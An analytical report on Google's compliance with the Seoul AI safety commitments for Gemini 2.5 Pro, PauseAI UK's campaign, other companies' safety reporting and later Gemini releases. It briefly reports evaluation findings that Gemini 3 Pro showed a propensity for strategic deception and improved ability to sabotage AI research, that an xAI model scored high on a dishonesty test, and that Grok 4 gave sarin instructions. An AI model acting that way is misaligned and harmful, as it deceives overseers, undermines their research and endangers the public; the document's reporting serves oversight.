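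That is a fair argument about how the paragraphs fit together, but even if it is right, the exceptions hardly apply to the information Google withheld. An attacker gains nothing from learning that UK AISI has a model. Belfield pointed out months before the dispute that the exception for commercial secrecy "calls for proportionality". Google had already released the model, so naming a government tester couldn't have revealed its launch plans.

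Belfield also suggested that when information really is risky to disclose, a company can publish a limited statement and give the details to its home government or another trusted party. In Belfield's example, a company might tell the public that its computer security is adequate and tell governments exactly what protections it has. Similarly, Google could have confirmed that UK AISI was testing the model and kept the findings private.

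The exceptions apply a little more plausibly to private testers, whose contracts may be confidential. But Belfield said that even before training, companies could tell the public or trusted partners who the outside evaluators would be and how many weeks they would have. In August Google named three private testers, and this caused no obvious harm.

Google would have a better excuse if the British government had asked it to keep quiet. The minister's answers in July didn't mention any testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would fit such a request, but neither she nor Google has said the government made one.

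This is PauseAI's strongest claim. Google broke paragraph VIII from April until August 2025, on the more natural reading of the text. "Explicitly violated" is a bit too strong, because the text doesn't clearly require an explanation for each model and Google had given a general one. The August answer only partly repaired the breach, because it left out the testing dates and any role the American government had.

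### The claims and the verdicts

| Claim | Seoul wording | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "experimental" release was a deployment | "Deploy" is undefined | All free users had the model within days | Yes, on any ordinary meaning |
| Google reported too late | "Publicly report", with no date | First card after 22 days, dangerous-capability results after 34 | Wording kept, purpose poorly served |
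| Google didn't assess the risks before deployment | "Assess the risks", including before deployment | Google says it tested first, but it relied partly on Gemini 2.0 results for severe risks | No breach shown; the assessment may have been thin |
| Google neglected external evaluation | "Should" consider results "as appropriate" | UK AISI got the model after release; the private testers' dates are unknown | Wording kept, purpose missed for UK AISI |
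| Google didn't explain the role of governments | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved | General account in April, no direct answer about this model until August | Probable breach, partly repaired in August |

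## How other companies kept the same kinds of promise

Google was one of several companies that handled safety reports badly in 2025. Stein-Perlman wrote on LessWrong that Google ranked third or better among AI companies at publishing test results, and that Meta and xAI were "far worse". If that is right, it may seem unfair that PauseAI accused only Google.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI in 2025

OpenAI, Meta and xAI also signed the Seoul commitments. In 2025, each released at least one model whose safety report was late, thin or missing.

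| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February | 22 days after release |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | First card after 22 days, dangerous-capability results after 34 |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April | Short card, public by 9 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | None |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | Public by 17 April |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 20 August, 42 days after release |

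OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is the closest match to the Google case. The delay was the same, and OpenAI also said it had already done the testing. But TIME treated the delay as an exception for OpenAI, which had published same-day reports for GPT-5 and other recent launches.

OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI's defence is reasonable, since the Seoul text covers only frontier models. Google couldn't have used the same defence, because it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leading model.

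Despite that defence, the public knew less about GPT-4.1 than about Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI promoted the model as more capable than its older GPT-4o, which had tested below the company's danger threshold for some risks. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

Meta was quicker than Google to publish a model card, but Kahn and Nolan judged its Llama 4 card similar in length and detail to Google's card of 16 April. Safety experts criticised both. Google added detailed results within two weeks.

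The xAI case is the worst of these, although TIME's account of it was not quite right. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company appeared to have skipped publishing a safety report. TIME repeated on 29 August that there was still no report, but xAI had published one by then. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, and outsiders had read it by 22 August at the latest.

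The card contains the kind of dangerous-capability results that Google first published after 34 days, so xAI took only eight days longer to publish such results. xAI's results were more worrying, though. On a test of virology lab troubleshooting, Grok 4 answered 60% to 71% of the questions correctly, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI relied on filters and refusals to prevent misuse, and reported that the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests in its main tests.

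*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch blog, disputes that account. According to the post, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it launched in July, and about a week after xAI published the card, it still gave instructions for making the nerve agent sarin when asked directly. It began refusing such requests soon afterwards.

The same post describes a change relevant to paragraph VIII, the promise to explain the role of outsiders. In the first version of the card, xAI named UK AISI as a tester of the model. On 21 or 22 August it removed the name without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. It kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4 weaker at hacking than a human professional. xAI may have had an innocent reason, such as a request from UK AISI, but it gave none. Google at least made the opposite change,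 disclosing information it had first left out.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that exceeded a limit in the company's new safety framework. The framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, and the model scored 71.9%. xAI argued in the model card that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding, but the framework contains no such exception. Keeping to one's own risk thresholds is central to the Seoul commitments, so this looks like a more serious failure than a late report.

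After that, xAI documented its models more regularly. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* is dated 19 September 2025, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* 17 November 2025 and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* 7 April 2026.

### A study of the White House commitments

Studies that score many companies in the same way leave less room for cherry-picking than comparisons of individual models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where a company's own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

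Google came third with 76.7%, behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%). Meta scored 66.7%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, and all scored above 60%. xAI wasn't in the study because it hadn't signed.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Their average score was 17% in the study's text, but a table in the study implies 23%, because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the table. Google scored 33%. These low scores don't prove that security was poor, because a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret.

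Google met six of the seven indicators for public reporting, which is closer to the dispute over Gemini. It missed the one on publishing the adversarial tests used to decide whether a model is fit to release. It also got no point for sharing information with governments, even though it had given earlier Gemini models to UK AISI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got that point, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

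Google can't use its good score as a defence. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, twelve weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also scored companies against the White House commitments, which are a different text from the Seoul commitments. None of their 30 indicators covers whether a company explains the role of outsiders, which paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments does cover, or how soon after a release it publishes its report. A company could therefore publish every report months late and still get full marks for reporting.

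The study shows how hard vague promises are to judge. Its two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their decisions, and the researchers named ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreement.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader comparison about twice a year. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Independent experts then grade each company in six areas, and the institute averages the grades on a scale where an A is 4.0.

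Google DeepMind has come third in each of the last three editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The July 2025 edition, published during PauseAI's campaign, placed it behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The December 2025 edition gave it a C (2.08), well above xAI (1.17) and Meta (1.10). The July 2026 edition, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators, gave it another C (2.01), while Meta rose to 1.32 and xAI fell to 0.65, an F.

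These grades cover much more than safety reports, including privacy, military use and whistleblowing. One indicator in the 2026 edition is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so the index partly measures agreement with campaigners. One of the seven experts, David Krueger, was listed as a speaker at PauseCon.

The most relevant indicator is the one on outside testing before deployment. The Future of Life Institute compiled this version in November 2025:

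| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access for any tester |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including UK AISI and its American counterpart | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not given |
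| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Google looks good in this comparison on length of access but poor on openness. The institute didn't name Google's testers, although the company had named several to TIME in August. The access figures come largely from the companies, and the institute says it can't verify such claims. xAI comes out best on length of access, which is a reason not to read much into that measure.

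The entry for Google also depends on what "deployment" means. It describes access to the 6 May preview, which became public that day. If the testers had that version for the full five weeks before 6 May, they would have started on 1 April, a week after the original launch. If they started later, some of their "pre-deployment" testing took place on a model that was already public. Either way, the entry does not show that anyone outside Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March.

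By the 2026 edition, several companies, including Google, were naming their outside testers. Meta, which had previously not mentioned outside testing, listed eight organisations. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 did not name any.

### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

Several groups have tracked the Seoul commitments directly, but mostly by looking at the safety frameworks that were due by February 2025.

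The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that month. It found that ten of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group didn't give Google's grade in its announcement, but it credited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The grades came out a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro.

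METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published a framework, including Google DeepMind, but does not score them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The scores measure what companies say they will do, so a company with an excellent framework could still publish a report late.

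The AI Safety Index also has a Seoul indicator, with the same limitation. In 2026 it recorded that Google had published its framework and was still implementing it, while Meta had substantially implemented its own. This puts Meta ahead of Google despite its thin Llama 4 card. None of these trackers checks whether a company explained which governments had tested a given model, so none can confirm or refute PauseAI's main charge.

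### Whether Google was a fair target

Stein-Perlman was right about the ranking. Google came third in the White House study and in all three editions of the index, and in most respects xAI handled Grok 4 worse than Google handled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Joseph Miller gave TIME the simplest reason for targeting Google, which was that it was nearby. A defender of the letter pointed out on LessWrong that Google DeepMind was the only frontier AI company with its headquarters in Britain. British politicians have more influence over a large London employer than over a company in California, so location is a good reason for the choice, though it has nothing to do with how badly Google behaved.

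The same defender argued that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations on safety, whereas Google DeepMind's was comparatively good and few people knew about its breach. Uncomfortably, this means a company attracts more criticism for having behaved better in the past. But a campaign against Google could tell people something new, and a company that values its reputation is more likely to respond.

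Another commenter suggested that Google deserved more attention because it was further ahead in AI than Meta or xAI. PauseAI described Gemini 2.5 Pro as "arguably the most capable AI model released by any company" at the time. This reply fits the scope of the Seoul commitments well, though it was stronger in the spring than in late August, when xAI had already released Grok 4 and was claiming state-of-the-art results for it. The protest on 30 June could hardly have been about Grok 4, which came out nine days later.

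PauseAI can fairly be criticised because neither the letter nor its background document names another company as having broken the commitments. A politician who read only those documents might have concluded that Google's conduct was unusual. In April, Kevin Bankston had referred to more than one company, telling Fortune that the failures of "some of the major labs" were disappointing because those companies had promised such reports.

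Each company signed the Seoul commitments for itself, and nothing in the text excuses one signatory because another has done worse. If Google broke paragraph VIII, xAI's deletion of UK AISI's name wouldn't make Google less responsible.

Other companies' conduct does help in interpreting the vaguer parts of the text. The preamble refers to "current best practices", and what leading developers do is some evidence of what those are. OpenAI published a report on o3 and o4-mini within a day of releasing them, in the same week that Google published its first card for a model that had been out for three weeks. This makes it harder for Google to argue that a prompt report was impractical, although the text sets no deadline and OpenAI's own delay with Deep Research shows that prompt reporting wasn't universal. OpenAI and Anthropic also named UK AISI as a tester of their 2025 models, which weakens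 any argument that Google had to keep such information secret.

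## September 2025 to December 2026: what changed afterwards

Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, 81 days after PauseAI UK published its letter. The letter demanded that Google define deployment, set a timeline for reports and give details of testers. There is no public sign that Google formally accepted any of these demands, so the best evidence of its response is how it handled its later models.

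### The Gemini 3 Pro release

Google again avoided calling a model finished when it released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview", but it made the model available to everyone in the Gemini app on the first day. *Bringing Gemini 3 to Enterprise* (Tiwary, 2025) announced access for developers and businesses the same day.

In April 2025, Google had given the "experimental" label as its reason for not publishing a model card. The label made no difference with Gemini 3, whose launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, directed readers to a model card. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter wrote that Google had supplied the card and safety results with the release "rather than a month later".

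Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and the longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) give only the month of publication. The longer report came out at most 12 days after the model's launch, compared with 34 days for the equivalent results on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google also justified releasing Gemini 3 Pro differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which it had relied partly on tests of the previous model. Google DeepMind wrote that it had run its "full suite of early warning evaluations" for Gemini 3 Pro and judged from the results that the model was "acceptable for deployment". It ran some of these tests on a slightly earlier version, but the difference between that version and the released model is much smaller than the difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

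In the same report, Google said its policy is to run the tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, and to assess later versions again if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. It didn't define "deployment", so it hasn't adopted PauseAI UK's definition. But it used the word for a model it was releasing as a preview, which would make it hard for Google to argue again that a preview release doesn't count as deployment.

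The results show why prompt reporting matters. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest attack-skills exercises, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The comparison isn't exact because Google had given the new model extra tools, including web search. Google's specialists counted two exercises that the model had solved through an unintended shortcut, because they thought it could probably have solved them properly.

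The model was therefore still above the cyberattack alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro had first reached. Google concluded that the model was below the critical capability level because it completed none of 13 new, harder exercises that simulate an attack from start to finish. The model had completed nearly all of the old exercises, so this conclusion relied heavily on the new ones, and Google called its results on those preliminary.

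### Who tested Gemini 3 Pro, and when

Google wrote in the launch post that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from "Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and more". Because the post was published on the day of release, UK AISI must have had the model before the public did. It had not had pre-deployment access to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The post has a note from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, followed by a longer announcement from two leaders of Google DeepMind, including Sir Demis Hassabis, to whom PauseAI UK had addressed its letter. The sentence about early access is in the announcement. It doesn't mention the letter, but it is the closest Hassabis is known to have come to answering it in public.

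"Early access" could mean two months or two days. Google didn't disclose how long UK AISI had the model, which version it examined or what it found. The phrases "bodies like" and "and more" also leave the list open.

Google gave less detail about who the outside testers were in the 25-page safety report than in the launch post. It didn't mention UK AISI, Apollo Research, Vaultis or Dreadnode, and referred throughout to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many groups took part in each test. The only outside tester it named was Panoplia Laboratories, which was using Gemini 2.5 Pro in a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work.

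The reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter complained about this too. They hoped the testers were reputable and perhaps included government institutes, but saw "nothing to verify that". They also argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer. This is a good reason to name testers, since a named group can contradict a company that misdescribes its work, whereas few people would know to ask an anonymous one.

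The report is clearer about the timing of outside testing than Google's documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that the outside groups had tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and that it had based its decision to deploy on both internal and external results, so at least some of this testing must have come before the release. Google said its own tests showed no material change in ability between that version and the final one, but outsiders cannot check this.

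One outside group found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists accepted that the model might occasionally deceive people in real use, but thought severe harm very unlikely because it was poor at staying hidden and at understanding its own situation. Another outside group found that it was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

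On nuclear and radiological weapons, the testers rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. On chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model could save time for people with technical training, but that it gave people with less training little help and sometimes made them do worse. Google published these findings in its own summaries, as it had in June, and did not publish any of the testers' reports.

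For Gemini 3 Pro, Google largely met the letter's request about reporting on a publicly accessible model and partly met its request about naming testers. It didn't set a timeline, so it made no commitment for the next model.

### The December agreement with UK AISI

Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced a wider partnership on 11 December 2025, about three weeks after the Gemini 3 release. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described a memorandum of understanding on safety research, under which the company would share its "proprietary models, data and ideas" with UK AISI and the two would publish joint work.

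They chose three subjects. The first is how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The second is whether a model can harm people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly. The third is how AI might affect jobs, which they planned to predict by simulating real-world tasks.

This agreement is about research. In the announcement, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to show UK AISI each new model before release or set a minimum testing period. Sharing proprietary models could include sharing unreleased ones, but the company didn't commit to that. Giving UK AISI another flagship model late wouldn't clearly break the agreement as announced.

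Isaac and Larter also wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". UK AISI did test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Isaac and Larter did not mention that it got access to the model late.

### Gemini 4

Google's next big releases were three Gemini 4 models, which it opened to the public within 36 days in the autumn of 2026. The table compares them with the two earlier flagships and leaves out smaller models, such as the Flash series.

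| Model | Public release | Safety documents | What Google disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | First card 16 April, dangerous-capability results 28 April, technical report 17 June | No names until 29 August; UK AISI got the model after release |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card at release, longer report the same month | Early access for UK AISI; Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode named in the launch post |
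| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Card dated 13 October, longer report the same month | Several sections on independent testing in the longer report |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026, after limited access from 28 October | Date unconfirmed | Part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" doesn't mean that Google published nothing. The comparison is firm for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon and open for the other two.

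Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google DeepMind lists the model card under the same date, and a separate post on the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), also has that date.

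Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It has a general section on independent external testing and further sections on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also assessed at length whether AI was speeding up its own research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", a firmer answer than the "likely no" it gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

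On 28 October, Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders access to Carbon through the Fairwind Program, and said it would widen access once it had gathered feedback and improved the safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It made Carbon generally available 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

This limited release was much closer to the "gradual approach to deployment" that Google had described to the OECD than the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Google also had good reason for caution, since it was promoting Carbon as its strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). By PauseAI UK's definition, Google deployed Carbon on 10 November, because the public couldn't use it before then.

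TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, reports second-hand that Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. If the entry is right, Google volunteered the kind of information about US government testing that it hadn't given reporters about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Saying that it was taking part is still vaguer than saying that a named agency tested the model on certain dates.

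The safety documents for Carbon are harder to date. The newest entry in one version of Google DeepMind's list is from 5 November, and the one below it is Argon's, from 13 October. Google therefore seems not to have listed a card for Carbon in the first week outsiders used it. It may have added one when it opened the model to everyone on 10 November.

Neon followed eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). According to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), it replaced Argon in the Gemini app, so it quickly reached a large audience.

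At this pace, it matters whether Google reports on every model or only on every family of models. In April 2025, Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". If that policy still holds, the Argon report could be the main document for all of Gemini 4, even though Google considers Carbon more capable. Google's policy of reassessing markedly better versions doesn't settle this, because it covers testing rather than publication. PauseAI UK's demand for details of the testers "for each release" would require Google to publish those details for every model it releases.

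### Did the letter cause the change?

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, noted in his review of the group's year that Google gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. He implied a connection but did not claim outright that the letter was the cause.

The letter came early enough that it could have changed Google's plans. Outside groups had up to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the testers of Gemini 3 Pro needed about as long, Google would have had to hand over the model by mid-October, more than six weeks after the letter.

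Google's wording is better evidence. In the launch post, Google named the same four organisations it had named to TIME in August. It also mentioned UK AISI's early access there, though the post mostly promotes a product and Google could have left the subject to a safety document. Someone at the company seems to have expected questions about it. This suggests that the letter and the coverage affected what Google disclosed, but it is weaker evidence that they affected UK AISI's access.

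There are several other explanations for the access and the faster reporting, and more than one could be true:

- **Earlier criticism.** Questions from Fortune and complaints from experts went back to April 2025, and Google had already improved its reporting by June, before PauseAI's protest.
- **Existing ties.** Given Google's reputation in 2024 for early access, the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse, in which case Google was returning to its usual practice.
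- **Greater danger.** Google dated its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) 1 August, four weeks before the letter. It later disclosed that this model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it couldn't at first rule out the critical level itself. A company in that position has its own reasons to want outside opinions.
- **A new framework.** Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, 24 days after the letter. Google probably began a revision on that scale well before the letter came out.
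- **New rules.** The European Union and California were both turning parts of what Google had promised at Seoul into firmer duties.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, and Google said that month that it would sign. The code's requirement on outside testing is much firmer than the Seoul wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must also give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources.

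The code could explain why Google commissioned outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro and considered the results before release. It explains UK AISI's involvement less well, because UK AISI belongs to a government outside the EU and a company could satisfy the requirement with private evaluators alone.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is a better explanation for the later models than for Gemini 3 Pro. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it, and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Google had no such duty when it released Gemini 3 Pro, though it could have been preparing for the law. By the time of Argon, publishing a same-day report was a legal duty as well as a voluntary promise.

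Google hasn't explained the change, whether in the launch post, the Gemini 3 Pro safety report or the December announcement, and UK AISI has made no known statement about it. The letter may well have influenced how openly Google discussed UK AISI. There is much less reason to think it secured the early access, since the main evidence is that the access came afterwards. The most useful evidence would be the date Google agreed to give UK AISI the model, because an agreement before 29 August would rule out the letter as the cause.

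### Parliament and the march

The letter's effect on PauseAI UK's relations with politicians is easier to trace. In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber of the House of Commons. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate and helped organise it, and several MPs who had signed the letter spoke.

PauseAI UK also sent a memo to all MPs before the debate and drafted some of the speeches. The debate is therefore good evidence that the group could get politicians who had signed to do further work, but weaker evidence of independent concern in Parliament. Westminster Hall debates let MPs press a minister for answers, but MPs can't pass laws there.

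In a press release of 28 February 2026, PauseAI complained that despite the government's promises on AI safety there had been "no new legislation, not even a consultation". Ministers had reportedly delayed their planned AI bill a year earlier.

PauseAI UK turned to smaller measures. It worked on amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including one to ensure that UK AISI is told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It also began campaigning for a law on liability for harm caused by AI, which it thought was the most useful measure Britain could realistically pass in the short term. Neither the amendments nor the liability law would make developers show their models to UK AISI before release.

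The complaint of 28 February accompanied PauseAI's next big protest, in which about 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI put the number at "more than 300" on the day, and Miller later wrote "around 300". That was about five times the turnout outside Google DeepMind the previous June.

PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm that existing AI products do. Miller wrote that the two groups were represented in equal numbers, which would put PauseAI's own contingent at perhaps 150, still more than double its turnout in June.

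The demands had changed as well. Eight months after asking Google for "basic accountability", PauseAI was campaigning openly for its main aim, a pause. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support one. PauseAI said Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had already backed a pause in principle, and called on the others, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, to do the same. The press release does not mention the Seoul commitments or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

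PauseAI still gave some attention to company promises. The same week, it held a conference at the European Parliament, where Brando Benifei, a leading author of the EU's AI Act, argued that the code of practice could be extended to models that companies use only internally. This would address Zach Stein-Perlman's objection that most of the danger comes before a public release.

PauseAI UK was still very small and cost about £100,000 a year to run. In mid-2026 it was looking for new donors because its funding from the international group was about to end.

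### The Paris Call

Companies were still making voluntary promises in much the same language at the end of 2026. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not.

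Nobody can accuse Google of breaking the Paris Call, because Google did not sign it. Google would have given up little by signing, since the Call's "where appropriate" leaves a company about as much freedom as the "as appropriate" it had accepted at Seoul. Google DeepMind says its own policy is to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". Rules in Europe and California now give "required" some force, but Google can still choose whether to give UK AISI a model before release.
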